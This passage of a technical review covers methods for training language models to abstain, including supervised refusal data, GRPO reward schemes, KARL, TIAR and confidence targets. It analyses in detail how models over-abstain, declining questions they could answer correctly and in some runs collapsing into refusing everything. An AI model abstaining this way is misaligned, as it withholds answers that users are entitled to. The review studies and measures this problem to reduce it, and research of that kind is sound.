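The number of refusals in the training data affects how often the model abstains. When Becker and colleagues kept the same filter but reduced the refusals from 302 to 100, the model declined to write 66 biographies instead of 252. It made more supported claims in total, but the share of its claims that were supported fell from 56.2% to 43.9%. *Refusal Tokens* (2024) reports an experiment that mixed up to 2,000 refusals into general training data and measured how often the model then declined TriviaQA questions. Marking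 each refusal with a special token reduced the spread of refusals to these ordinary questions, but it helped less as the number of refusals grew.

The ratio is far from the whole explanation, though. Zhu and colleagues kept GRAIT's ratio at 1:4 and varied only which known questions were used as the answered examples. The table shows the results for Llama 3 on MMLU.

| Known questions used in training | Correct | Wrong | Declined |
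|---|---|---|---|
| Highest correctness | 50.4% | 6.9% | 42.7% |
| Random | 61.4% | 20.5% | 18.1% |
| Lowest correctness | 64.0% | 25.3% | 10.7% |

The random version is close to the basic recipe (63.9% correct and 21.6% wrong), though it still uses gradients to choose the refusals. Most of GRAIT's effect on this test therefore comes from pairing refusals with questions the model knows very well. A model trained this way may learn to answer only when it is about as sure as it was on those questions, which has much the same effect as a stricter threshold.

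Another explanation, from Zhu and colleagues, is that less well-known questions resemble unknown ones, which makes it harder for the model to learn to refuse. But then static conflict would make models answer too often, whereas the CRaFT work proposes that it makes them refuse too often.

Becker and colleagues found a similar pattern. Every training set had 302 refusals and 1,777 answers, but they varied how many of the knowledge-dependent claims in the answers were known to the model. With only known claims, the model declined to write 214 of the 500 biographies. With half known and half unknown claims it declined 13, and with only unknown claims it declined 4. Refusals in the training data had little effect on these prompts when the data also trained the model to state unknown claims.

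### Tracing abstention to single examples

All of these methods change a large part of the training set. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, instead looked for the individual examples that most affect abstention. They used influence functions, which estimate how a model's behaviour would change if one training example had slightly more weight. They measured behaviour as the probability of an abstaining response to 300 questions, most of which had no known answer or rested on a false premise.

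For each of four models with 1 to 7 billion parameters, the researchers ranked 64,000 general training examples and selected the top and bottom 1,600 (2.5% each). They retrained each model after deleting the selected examples, doubling their weight, or replacing their responses with either an abstention or a promise to comply.

Deleting examples or giving them extra weight had weak and inconsistent effects, sometimes opposite to the prediction. Rewriting the same examples had much larger effects. Rewriting them as abstentions made the model abstain more, and rewriting them as promises to comply made it abstain less. Both effects were generally larger than when the researchers rewrote random examples. The next table shows the results of rewriting as abstentions the examples that the ranking predicted would weaken abstention most. Accuracy is the share of all test questions on which the model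 chose correctly between answering and abstaining.

| Unchanged → random rewriting → selected rewriting | Recall | Precision | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2 1B | 35% → 39% → 49% | 66% → 66% → 62% | 64% → 64% → 63% |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 48% → 48% → 63% | 75% → 67% → 64% | 69% → 66% → 69% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 42% → 47% → 49% | 73% → 72% → 72% | 67% → 69% → 68% |
| OLMo2 7B | 47% → 50% → 63% | 77% → 73% → 68% | 70% → 70% → 70% |

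Luo and colleagues call the over-refusal penalty minor and point to higher F1 scores. But accuracy barely changed, so the models added about as many unwarranted abstentions as warranted ones. The rewriting made them more willing to abstain but not much better at judging when to do so.

The rankings carried over between models to some extent. Examples chosen with the 1-billion-parameter model generally affected the other three models more than random examples did, so searching with a small model could reduce the computation needed for large ones.

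For over-abstention, the results suggest that deleting a few harmful refusals from the training data may achieve little, and that replacing them with other responses could work better. Luo and colleagues did not test this directly. Their test questions concern whether a question can be answered at all, rather than whether a particular model knows the answer, and their promises to comply contain no answers. A direct test would replace the most influential mistaken refusals with the correct answers, then count how many questions the model goes back to answering, among those it knows the answers to.

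## Reinforcement-learning experiments that reward abstention

Supervised fine-tuning sets the refusal targets before training starts, based on what the untuned model could answer. Reinforcement learning rewards responses the model gives during training. If the model learns to answer a question halfway through, a correct answer then earns a reward, so the dynamic conflict that CRaFT was built to remove should not arise. Reinforcement learning usually preserves more correct answers than supervised fine-tuning, but some runs end with a model that abstains on every question.

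### The ternary reward and GRPO

The usual ternary reward gives 1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. The penalty L for a wrong answer is therefore 1, so under the L/(1 + L) rule the model should answer whenever its chance of being right is more than 50%.

Most studies optimise this reward with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which scores each response against other responses to the same question:

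1. Sample a group of responses to one question, often eight.
2. Give each response i a reward rᵢ.
3. Calculate its advantage, Aᵢ = (rᵢ − group mean) / group standard deviation.
4. Make responses with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable.

If all eight responses earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

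*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2026; first released in September 2025) used GRPO with the ternary reward. The paper explains the benefit with a group of responses that contains one abstention and one wrong answer. A binary reward, which counts only correct answers as successes, gives both the same score and so does not train the model to prefer abstaining, whereas the ternary reward scores the abstention higher.

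The advantages in a larger group depend on the mix of responses. The table lists these advantages for three groups of eight, each with two abstentions.

| Other six responses | Correct answer | Abstention | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 wrong | none | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 1 correct, 5 wrong | +2.12 | +0.71 | −0.71 |
| 5 correct, 1 wrong | +0.71 | −0.71 | −2.12 |

When wrong answers outnumber correct ones, the group mean is below zero and an abstention is reinforced, even if the group contains a correct response, as the second row shows. Wei and colleagues' description of abstention as penalised in any group with a correct response is therefore too broad. In their training runs, though, abstention did become rarer in groups with a correct response and more common in groups without one. Under the binary reward, it fell almost to zero.

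### TruthRL with and without retrieved documents

The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B on CRAG, a benchmark for answering questions using retrieved documents. They tested both models on CRAG and three other question sets. The table gives Llama's averages over the four sets, as shares of all questions.

| Correct / wrong / abstained (%) | Without documents | With documents |
|---|---|---|
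| Prompt only | 32.1 / 53.1 / 14.8 | 37.7 / 54.1 / 8.2 |
| R-Tuning | 19.9 / 33.5 / 46.6 | 40.1 / 48.8 / 11.1 |
| Binary reward | 36.7 / 63.3 / 0.0 | 52.2 / 47.7 / 0.1 |
| Ternary reward (TruthRL) | 31.0 / 20.5 / 48.5 | 44.4 / 18.8 / 36.8 |

Without documents, TruthRL cut wrong answers by about three fifths compared with the prompted model, while correct answers fell by only 1.1 percentage points. With documents, it cut wrong answers by almost two thirds, and correct answers rose by 6.7 points. It attempted 51.5% of questions without documents and got about 60% of those right. With documents, it attempted 63.2% and got about 70% right.

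The model trained with the binary reward is a better baseline for estimating how many correct answers were lost to abstention, because it had the same kind of training but almost never abstained. With documents, it got 52.2% of the questions right, 7.8 points more than TruthRL. So despite its gain over the prompted model, TruthRL lost up to about 15% of the correct answers it could have learned to give. Without documents, the gap was 5.7 points.

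Results for Qwen were less favourable. Without documents, TruthRL cut the model's wrong answers from 61.4% to 12.9%, but its correct answers also fell, from 22.7% to 18.6%. With the binary reward, it answered 28.6% of questions correctly. The larger Llama 3.3 70B, tested on CRAG with documents, still answered about 58% of questions correctly after TruthRL, while its wrong answers fell from 26.4% to 17.3%.

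Wei and colleagues argue that TruthRL abstains because it recognises the limits of its knowledge, not because it is too cautious. They cite its results on a set of hard questions that almost no method answered correctly, where it abstained 84.5% of the time and answered the rest incorrectly. This shows that TruthRL declines questions it should decline, but not whether it also declines questions it could answer, because the set contained almost none of those.

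In a second experiment, the researchers varied the reward for abstaining and kept the other two rewards fixed. With a reward of −0.5, the model got 57.7% of the CRAG questions right and 26.9% wrong. Raising the reward to 0 cut wrong answers by 7.5 percentage points and correct answers by only 1.1. Raising it to 0.5 cut wrong answers by only another 3.6 points, while correct answers fell by another 6.1.

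### How normalisation erases the size of the penalty

In standard GRPO, raising the penalty for errors to make a model more cautious, or lowering it to reduce abstentions, often makes no difference. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He et al., 2026) derives the reason.

Suppose a group contains only two reward values, and a share ρ of the responses earns the higher one. Call the gap between the two values d. The higher reward is then (1 − ρ)d above the group mean, the lower one is ρd below it, and the standard deviation is d√(ρ(1 − ρ)). Dividing by the standard deviation cancels d and leaves advantages of

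√((1 − ρ)/ρ) for the higher reward and −√(ρ/(1 − ρ)) for the lower one.

Only the proportions matter. Take a group with six wrong answers and two abstentions, so that ρ = 0.25:

| | An error costs 1 | An error costs 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Group mean | −0.75 | −6.75 |
| Standard deviation | 0.433 | 3.897 |
| Abstention minus mean | +0.75 | +6.75 |
| Wrong answer minus mean | −0.25 | −2.25 |
| Advantage of an abstention | +1.73 | +1.73 |
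| Advantage of a wrong answer | −0.58 | −0.58 |

A penalty of 0.01 would give the same advantages. Only a penalty of zero removes the push towards abstention, because wrong answers and abstentions then earn the same reward.

The size of the penalty affects the advantages only in groups that contain all three outcomes. He and colleagues found that such groups were rare and became rarer during training. Their method, designed to make one model follow many confidence targets, subtracts the group mean but does not divide by the standard deviation. When they restored the division, the model abstained at nearly the same rate for every target.

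### The slide into universal abstention

When a group contains only wrong answers and abstentions, the abstentions always get a positive advantage, which is largest when they are rare. One abstention grouped with seven wrong answers gets an advantage of +2.65. A model that sees many hard questions early in training can therefore become much more cautious within a few updates.

In *KARL*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) call this the abstention trap. They sampled a group of eight responses to each question from Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. Only groups that mix abstentions with other responses directly affect abstention, and most of these contained no correct answer. When they trained Llama on Natural Questions with the ternary reward, accuracy dropped early at every batch size they tried. At the smallest, 64 questions per update, the model soon abstained on every question.

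A model that nearly always abstains can hardly recover, because most of its groups contain only abstentions and so offer no different responses to compare. If it abstains 95% of the time, about two thirds of its groups of eight contain only abstentions (0.95⁸ ≈ 0.66). At 100%, no group gives any training signal.

Poor grading can have a similar effect. When Wei and colleagues replaced their language-model grader with a rule-based one, the TruthRL model answered 3.6% of the questions wrong and almost none right, and abstained on the rest. A likely reason is that reference answers omit many valid wordings, so a rule-based grader marks some correct answers as wrong and thus favors abstaining more than it should.

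### KARL's two-stage remedy

KARL's reward for a response depends on the other responses in its group of eight. If at least one of the eight is correct, the question counts as solvable, and correct answers earn 1 while wrong answers and abstentions earn −1. If none is correct, abstentions earn 1 and wrong answers earn −1. Classifying questions this way resembles labeling them for supervised tuning, except that KARL updates the labels throughout training.

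The new reward alone does not avoid the trap, because groups without a correct answer still push the model towards abstention. Training therefore has two stages. In the first, half of the questions use a binary reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, so groups without a correct answer have no effect. The other half use KARL's reward, which preserves some abstention. The second stage uses KARL's reward for every question.

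Gao and colleagues trained all their models on Natural Questions. TriviaQA tests how well the behaviour carries over.

| Llama 3.1 8B, correct / wrong / abstained (%) | Natural Questions | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 38.7 / 55.3 / 6.0 | 71.6 / 27.1 / 1.3 |
| Supervised, always answers | 40.0 / 60.0 / 0.0 | 70.2 / 29.8 / 0.0 |
| R-Tuning | 24.8 / 18.4 / 56.8 | 55.4 / 8.7 / 35.9 |
| Binary reward | 56.3 / 43.7 / 0.0 | 76.8 / 23.2 / 0.0 |
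| Ternary reward | 34.9 / 11.5 / 53.6 | 61.4 / 6.3 / 32.3 |
| KARL | 42.7 / 16.7 / 40.6 | 67.9 / 8.6 / 23.5 |

KARL gave more correct answers than the ternary reward in all eight comparisons (two models on four question sets), but also more wrong ones. The ternary reward was designed to maximise correct answers minus wrong ones, yet KARL scored higher on that measure in seven of the eight comparisons. The ternary models had therefore mostly abstained more than their own reward justified. The exception was Qwen on Natural Questions, where KARL answered many more questions and got nearly half of those wrong.

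The results depend heavily on the mix of rewards in the first stage. With no binary reward, correct answers on Natural Questions fell to 36.0% and abstentions rose to 50.0%. With only the binary reward, the model completely stopped abstaining, and the second stage could not bring abstention back because there were no abstentions left to reward. Training on easy questions, which the untuned model got right about 90% of the time, also nearly eliminated abstention. The model abstained on 0.5% of the test questions and got 51.0% wrong.

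KARL also defines solvable questions generously. If the model gets a question right once in eight attempts, abstaining earns no more reward than a wrong answer, even though the other seven answers are wrong. This protects correct answers, but it's a poor fit for uses where errors do serious harm.

### Rewards that follow the success rate

Pan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *TIAR*, also adjust abstention to the difficulty of each question, but on a graded scale. They add 1 − 2p̂ to the advantage of each abstention, where p̂ is the share of attempted responses in the group that are correct. The adjustment is +1 if every attempt fails, 0 if half succeed and −1 if all succeed.

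They add 1 − 2p̂ after normalisation because using it as the reward for abstaining would raise the group mean on hard questions and shrink the advantage of the rare correct answers. When they tried this, average accuracy fell from 67.07% to 66.31% and abstention barely improved.

The adjustment does not change the point at which abstaining becomes worthwhile. An attempt earns 2p̂ − 1 on average, which is more than an abstention reward of either 0 or 1 − 2p̂ when p̂ is above 0.5. TIAR increases the incentive to attempt above that point and to abstain below it. In the group with six wrong answers and two abstentions, it raises the advantage of abstaining from +1.73 to +2.73, which strengthens the signal that Gao and colleagues blame for the trap. The main runs lasted only 20 training steps, too few to show much about whether this would lead to a collapse later.

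TIAR's benefit over the plain ternary reward was small. On AbstentionBench, a collection of datasets that mostly test whether a model declines unanswerable questions, TIAR had higher abstention F1 on 17 of 31 datasets and higher accuracy on 11 of 24. Its average accuracy was 72.6%, compared with 72.7% for the ternary reward. The paper's abstract reports that TIAR had the best F1 scores in five of six categories, but the detailed results, which cover one dataset per category, show it best or tied for best in two categories with Llama and three with Qwen3 8B.

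Pan and colleagues ran each version once, so chance may explain why an adjustment of 0.3 times the normal size did worse than both the full adjustment and none. They don't report coverage, so readers can't calculate how many correct answers TIAR withheld.

### Separate models for separate penalties

Reinforced Hesitation, the method in *Honesty over Accuracy*, trains a new model for each penalty. The researchers used Dr. GRPO, a GRPO variant that doesn't divide by the standard deviation of the rewards, so the size of the penalty affects training. The table gives results on the harder MATH problems for all five penalties. Its last column compares each model with the one in the row above.

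| Penalty | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Correct answers lost per error avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.5% | 11.4% | 0.1% | |
| 1 | 87.6% | 6.3% | 6.1% | 0.2 |
| 2 | 85.8% | 6.1% | 8.2% | 9 |
| 5 | 81.8% | 5.2% | 13.0% | 4.8 |
| 10 | 62.9% | 2.8% | 34.4% | 7.6 |

When the penalty rises from 5 to 10, a model that follows the answering rule perfectly should give up only questions on which it would get between 5 and 10 right for every one wrong. The observed ratio, shown in the last column, is 7.6. The ratios for the steps from 0 to 1 and from 2 to 5 are also within their expected ranges. The ratio for the step from 1 to 2 is not, but it is based on a change of only 0.2 points in wrong answers. On this task, most of the lost answers therefore seem to result from the chosen penalty. However, the researchers picked each model's training checkpoint using the same problems, which probably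 makes the results look somewhat better than they should.

Results were less clear on logic puzzles in which Qwen3 1.7B had to work out which islanders always lie and which always tell the truth. When trained with a penalty of 20, the model collapsed into abstaining on every puzzle and scored zero. The model trained with a penalty of 10 would have scored 0.56 per puzzle under the penalty of 20, so abstaining on every puzzle was a training failure rather than the best response to a harsh penalty. Leaving out the division is therefore not enough to prevent collapse.

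The model trained with a penalty of 10 had passed through a similar phase. Around step 80, it abstained on 97% of the easier puzzles, but by step 300 the figure was back to about 10%. Stopping the run at step 80 would have produced an almost useless model.

Even the finished model declined some puzzles that it probably could have solved. The researchers list five on which it abstained 69% to 100% of the time, although the model trained without a penalty solved them in 86% to 100% of its attempts. With a penalty of 10, answering is justified when the chance of success is above 91%. The unpenalised model's success rate was above that level on three of the five puzzles, so by that measure declining them was a mistake even at this penalty. Its success rate on the other two was slightly below 91%.

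Asking again recovered many of the lost answers. The model trained with a penalty of 1 solved 77.5% of the puzzles and abstained on 19.5% on the first attempt. When the researchers repeated each puzzle until the model gave an answer, up to 64 times, correct answers rose to 92.5% and abstentions fell to 0.5%. About four fifths of the new answers were right, well above the 50% accuracy needed to justify answering at this penalty.

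They also gave each question first to the model trained with the highest penalty, and whenever a model abstained, they passed the question to one trained with a lower penalty. On MATH, this raised correct answers to 90.0%, with an average of 1.58 queries per problem. But wrong answers rose to 10.0%, close to the 11.4% of the model trained without a penalty.

### Tuning the reward for abstaining

In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) trained two small models on MedMCQA, a set of multiple-choice questions from medical entrance exams. They kept the penalty for errors at 1 and varied the reward for abstaining, *a*. Answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining when the chance of being right exceeds (1 + *a*)/2.

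| Reward for abstaining | Answer above | Granite 3.3 2B: correct / wrong / abstained (%) | Qwen3 4B: correct / wrong / abstained (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 49.1 / 50.8 / 0.0 | 60.6 / 39.3 / 0.0 |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46.4 / 46.4 / 7.0 | 60.0 / 33.3 / 6.5 |
| 0 | 50% | 15.0 / 6.0 / 78.0 | 55.7 / 27.0 / 16.0 |
| 0.3 | 65% | 0.0 / 0.0 / 100.0 | 48.0 / 10.3 / 41.0 |

Granite went from answering nearly everything to declining nearly everything over a small range of rewards. Before training, it got about 47% of the questions right. A model that is poor at telling its right answers from its wrong ones should switch like this once the threshold passes its average accuracy, which happens between the second and third rows. Qwen was more accurate and changed more gradually.

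Training did not always beat simply adding "I don't know" as an option in the prompt. With that option, the untrained Qwen got 65.4% of questions right and 27.3% wrong. After training with a reward of 0, it had almost the same error rate but got only 55.7% right. The test set had only about 100 questions, so part of this difference could be chance.

The opposite problem appeared on MATH, where Granite had to write its own answers. Before training, it abstained on only 0.03% of the problems, so there were almost no abstentions to reward. Reinforcement learning with a reward of −0.25 raised its correct answers to 66%, but it still never abstained. Jha and colleagues then tried supervised tuning first, using "I don't know" as the target for a random 30% of the questions. After reinforcement learning with a reward of −0.5, that model got 35% right and 26% wrong. It had learned to abstain, but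 it gave just over half as many correct answers as the model trained with reinforcement learning alone.

### Compared with supervised tuning

The KARL experiments provide the closest match in error rates. On TriviaQA, Llama gave 8.7% wrong answers and 55.4% correct ones after R-Tuning, compared with 8.6% and 67.9% after KARL, a difference of 12.5 percentage points in correct answers. The plain ternary reward also produced more correct answers and fewer wrong ones than R-Tuning in this test.

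TruthRL's results for Llama support the same conclusion. Llama gave more correct answers and fewer wrong ones with TruthRL than with R-Tuning on all four question sets, whether or not it had documents. Qwen did so only on CRAG. On the other three sets, TruthRL training led Qwen to give more correct and more wrong answers than R-Tuning did when it had no documents, and fewer of both when it had them.

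But part of this advantage comes from reinforcement learning improving the models' answers, rather than from abstention. On Natural Questions, the binary reward raised Llama's correct answers to 56.3%, compared with 40.0% after ordinary supervised training. Comparing each abstaining model with an always-answering model trained in the same way is a fairer test of how well it chooses what to decline.

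| Llama 3.1 8B, compared with its always-answering counterpart | Natural Questions: correct answers lost | Natural Questions: errors avoided | TriviaQA: correct answers lost | TriviaQA: errors avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning | 38% | 69% | 21% | 71% |
| Ternary reward | 38% | 74% | 20% | 73% |
| KARL | 24% | 62% | 12% | 63% |

By this measure, the ternary reward was only slightly better than R-Tuning at choosing what to decline. Most of its lead over R-Tuning came from starting with more correct answers. KARL lost far fewer correct answers but also avoided fewer errors, so these figures can't show whether it was better at choosing what to decline or just declined less often. The comparison is approximate because each pair of models differs in more than its willingness to answer.

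Reward training seems to limit how far refusals spread to unfamiliar tasks. After training on CRAG, the R-Tuning version of Llama declined 91.3% of the school mathematics problems in GSM8K and solved 2.4%, while the TruthRL version declined 2.7% and solved 84.6%.

These studies lack a supervised baseline at several levels of caution. Wei and colleagues' version of R-Tuning labelled a question as unknown only if all 256 sampled answers were wrong. A threshold that labelled more questions as unknown would have produced more refusals and probably fewer errors, and it might have moved R-Tuning's results closer to TruthRL's or further away. Reinforced Hesitation and *Rewarding Intellectual Humility* vary the strength of the incentive to abstain, but neither compares its results with supervised tuning across a matching range of labelling thresholds. The main comparisons also do not require the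 trained model to answer the questions it declined, so the exact number of over-abstentions is unknown.

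## Thresholds fixed in training compared with thresholds set at use

The labelling threshold in supervised fine-tuning and the penalty for errors in reinforcement learning fix a model's caution before anyone uses it. The model is then equally cautious with every user, whether they want ideas for a pub quiz or the dose of a drug. To change this level of caution, a developer usually has to retrain the model.

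*Honesty over Accuracy* shows how a mismatch between the training penalty and the scoring penalty lowers a model's score. The researchers scored each of their MATH models under every penalty. The table gives the average score per problem for three of the five models.

| Penalty in training | Score if errors cost 0 | Score if errors cost 1 | Score if errors cost 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.890 | 0.781 | −0.202 |
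| 1 | 0.883 | 0.818 | 0.233 |
| 10 | 0.640 | 0.615 | 0.392 |

A user who loses ten points for each error would be better off with no answers than with the model trained without a penalty. A user who loses nothing from errors gets 64% of the problems right with the most cautious model and 89% with the least cautious. Keeping all five models avoids the mismatch but requires training and hosting five models.

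Stating the penalty to an ordinary model requires no extra training, but it worked badly on 2025 models. The same researchers told 11 of them that an error would cost up to 100 points, and none abstained on any of 1,273 medical questions. GPT-4o did abstain more often on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, where its rate rose from 4.9% to 20.8%. That is still far too low, because at a penalty of 100 an answer is worth giving only if it has at least a 99% chance of being right.

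Researchers have therefore trained models whose caution can be adjusted. The prompt can specify a caution level or a confidence target for the model to follow, or the model can report its confidence for outside software to check.

### A caution level in the instruction

In 2024, Cheng and colleagues built Idk-HIR, an adjustable version of their supervised training method. They labelled the same TriviaQA questions at ten thresholds, from one correct answer in ten samples to ten in ten, and merged the datasets. They prefixed each question with a sentence stating a "knowledge expression confidence level", which equals 1.1 minus the threshold. They also added a dataset containing only refusals, at level 0.

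If the untuned model got a question right seven times in ten, the question's target in the merged data is an answer at levels 0.4 to 1.0 and a refusal at levels 0.1 to 0.3. These copies of the question differ only in the stated level, so the model has to use the level to predict the right target.

The single model worked about as well as separate models trained for each threshold. It gave similar numbers of correct answers and warranted abstentions, and its truthful rate was slightly higher at every threshold. At the strictest threshold, it answered 27.4% of the TriviaQA questions correctly and made warranted abstentions on 48.6%, compared with 28.6% and 46.2% for ordinary supervised fine-tuning. Idk-HIR therefore makes over-abstention adjustable, but at a strict setting it withholds about as many correct answers as the method it is based on.

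The scale is also easy to misread. A user who sets the level to 0.9 is telling the model to answer questions that it got right only twice in ten attempts, though the number sounds cautious. No level corresponds to a particular accuracy, so a user who can tolerate one error in five has to find the right setting by trial.

### A reported confidence and an outside cut-off

Software outside the model can instead decide when to abstain. The model answers every question and reports its confidence, and the software withholds any answer whose confidence is below the user's threshold.

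Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, train models for this with RLCR, short for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. The model gives an answer and a confidence *q* between 0 and 1, and its reward is

y − (q − y)²,

where *y* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the model has probability *p* of being right, its average reward is 2pq − q². At *p* = 0.8, reporting 0.8 earns 0.64, while reporting 1.0 earns 0.60 and reporting 0.5 earns 0.55. An honest report always earns p², so the model also gains from choosing the answer most likely to be right.

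Some other scoring rules lack this second property. If the penalty were logarithmic instead of squared, a model with an even chance of being right would earn −0.19 on average, but it could earn 0 by giving an answer certain to be wrong and reporting zero confidence in it.

RLCR trains a model for every threshold a user might set at once, with equal weight on each. Suppose that at threshold *t* a right answer earns 1 − *t*, a wrong answer loses *t* and abstaining earns nothing. He and colleagues prove that the RLCR reward is exactly twice the average of this score over all thresholds from 0 to 1.

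Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on a version of HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from two passages, with some of those passages removed. Compared with ordinary reinforcement learning, RLCR reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 0.37 to 0.03 and lowered accuracy only from 63.0% to 62.1%. On six unfamiliar datasets, the gap was 0.21 after RLCR and 0.46 after ordinary training. A gap of 0.21 is still too large for a confidence threshold of 0.8 to guarantee close to 80% accuracy on a new kind of question.

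RLCR improved the ranking of answers by confidence less than it improved calibration. Its AUROC on HotpotQA was 0.69, slightly below the 0.72 obtained using the probabilities the ordinary model gave to the words of its answers. On the unfamiliar datasets, RLCR was ahead by 0.68 to 0.60. At an AUROC of about 0.7, Yona and colleagues' simulated model lost half its correct answers, so a cut-off applied outside the model can still withhold many correct answers.

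Coarse confidence scores add to the problem. He and colleagues found that their RLCR model reported only multiples of 0.1, although the prompt set no such limit. *Honesty over Accuracy* shows the likely effect in its MATH experiments. It compares a model trained for each error penalty with an RLCR model whose answers are withheld when its confidence falls below the matching threshold. The last column gives the penalty-trained model's lead in points per 100 problems, after subtracting the penalty for each error.

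| Penalty | Cut-off | RLCR: correct | RLCR: wrong | RLCR: withheld | Lead of the model trained for the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 87.3% | 7.4% | 5.3% | 1.5 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 80.9% | 5.8% | 13.2% | 4.4 |
| 5 | 0.83 | 80.9% | 5.8% | 13.3% | 4.0 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 42.7% | 2.6% | 54.7% | 18.6 |

Raising the cut-off from 0.67 to 0.83 changed almost nothing, but raising it to 0.91 withheld nearly half of the remaining correct answers. About 92% of the answers withheld in that last step were right. The model probably reported a confidence of 0.9 for many of them, which was accurate but just below the cut-off. At a penalty of 10, a cut-off of 0.83 would have earned about 23 points per 100 problems, compared with 17 at 0.91. A developer who uses reported confidence should therefore choose the cut-off by testing it on real questions, because the model may report confidence on a coarser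 scale than the formula assumes.

### A confidence target in the prompt

With a confidence target, the user states the threshold in the prompt and the model itself decides whether to answer. During training, a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer at target *t* costs t/(1 − t) points. This is the answering rule from the theory in reverse. There, a penalty of L implied a threshold of L/(1 + L), whereas here the user picks the threshold and the formula supplies the penalty. For a model that is 80% sure of its answer:

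| Target | Cost of an error | Average score for answering | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | +0.60 | Answer |
| 0.75 | 3 | +0.20 | Answer |
| 0.9 | 9 | −1.00 | Abstain |

He et al. describe the goal as an accuracy of at least *t* among the questions the model answers. But the rule applies to each question separately, which is stricter. Suppose a model has a 95% chance of being right on each of 50 questions and a 70% chance on each of another 50. At a target of 0.8, it should answer only the first 50, with 95% accuracy. Answering all 100 would give 35 more correct answers and still meet the goal, with 82.5% accuracy. A user who cares about the overall error rate should therefore set the target lower than the accuracy they want.

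*Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) proposes two checks on such a model, based on a target *t*. The model should be right on at least a share *t* of the questions it answers, and less than a share *t* of the questions it declines should be ones it would have got right. The second check directly tests for excessive caution, but it is lenient when the target is high. At a target of 0.9, a model could pass even if it would have correctly answered 85% of the questions it declined.

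### Why the first attempt ignored the target

Wu and colleagues tried to train such a model with their Explicit Risk Thresholding method. They drew a random target between 0 and 1 for each training example, stated the target and its penalty in the prompt, and trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on mathematics problems with GRPO. On problems from AIME, a hard school mathematics competition, the model's abstention and error rates hardly changed with the target. The model declined too often even at a target of 0, where wrong answers carry no penalty, and it often did worse than a model with ordinary training. The researchers blamed the noise that random targets add to training for these results.

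He and colleagues found a more specific cause. The target affected the reward only through the size of the penalty, and GRPO's division by the standard deviation cancels that size in any group of responses with only two reward values. Sampling 16 responses per question instead of 8, to get more groups with all three outcomes, did not solve the problem.

The division can't be the whole explanation, though. *Honesty over Accuracy*, whose version of GRPO leaves out the division, also reports an attempt to train a single adjustable model with penalties of 0, 1, 2, 5 and 10 stated in the prompt. The model abstained more as the penalty rose, but only by 8 percentage points from the lowest to the highest, compared with 34 points across the separately trained models. A model trained with a fixed penalty of 3.6, the average of the five, did slightly better. The adjustable model had apparently learned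 something close to a single compromise between the five penalties.

Wu and colleagues switched to training the model to report its confidence after their own attempt failed, using a reward equivalent to RLCR's. On a set of very hard mathematics problems, AUROC was 0.90, compared with 0.79 for ordinary reinforcement learning. They describe this as a skill that carries over to factual questions, but on SimpleQA the AUROC was 0.70. The model answered 5.8% of those questions correctly, and its confidence differed from its accuracy by about 46 points on average.

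### Three changes in RLEC

In October 2026 He and colleagues introduced RLEC (Reinforcement Learning with Explicit Confidence Targets), which changes the earlier method in three ways.

1. **No division by the standard deviation.** A larger penalty therefore gives a stronger push away from wrong answers.
2. **Bounded rewards.** Without the division, examples with high targets can swamp the rest, because an error costs 9 points at a target of 0.9 and 99 points at 0.99. RLEC multiplies all three rewards by (1 − t)ᵇ. At b = 1, a right answer earns 1 − t and a wrong one costs t, so no reward is larger than 1. All the rewards at a given target shrink by the same factor, so the point at which answering becomes worthwhile stays the same.
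3. **A schedule.** The value of *b* rises steadily from 0 to 1 during training. At the start, the gap between an abstention and an error is 81 times as large at a target of 0.9 as at 0.1. By the end it is 9 times as large. The early phase teaches the model to tell targets apart, and the later phase keeps training stable.

With *b* fixed at 0, the model also learned to distinguish targets, but its abstention rate fluctuated sharply. With *b* fixed at 1, the model abstained at nearly the same rate for every target. At *b* = 0.5, the rates separated only after about 400 training steps. This delay may help explain the weak result in *Honesty over Accuracy*, where the MATH models trained for no more than 150 steps, compared with nearly 600 for RLEC.

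The case for the schedule is weaker than the case for dropping the division. Averaged over all targets, fixed values of 0 and 0.5 both led to slightly more useful answering than the schedule. The researchers chose the schedule because it best preserved the model's ability to answer.

### How closely the model follows the target

He et al. trained Qwen3-4B on 15,000 mathematics problems and 15,000 HotpotQA questions, some with missing evidence, and tested it on eight benchmarks. As the target rose from 0.1 to 0.9, the average abstention rate rose from about 19% to 49%, and accuracy on attempted questions from about 68% to 81%. Models trained with TruthRL's fixed penalty or with Explicit Risk Thresholding barely changed.

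If those averages described a single test, correct answers would have fallen from about 55% of all questions to 41%, and wrong answers from 26% to 10%. The user would lose a quarter of the correct answers and avoid more than 60% of the errors. But the model's average accuracy of 81% was still below the user's target of 0.9.

Low targets lead to a much smaller loss of correct answers. On AIME problems, the researchers raised the target in steps of 0.01 and sampled 1,024 responses to each problem at each target. As the target rose through the lower values, the number of wrong answers fell quickly while the number of correct ones stayed almost level. The model also responded sensibly to targets up to 0.95, although the targets used in training went no higher than 0.90.

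The next table compares RLEC with RLCR. For a target accuracy t, a right answer earns 1 − t, a wrong one loses t and an abstention earns 0. Utility is the average score over ten targets from 0 to 0.9. The shortfall is the average amount by which accuracy on attempted questions fell below the target. The table gives both measures with all questions pooled and with each benchmark weighted equally.

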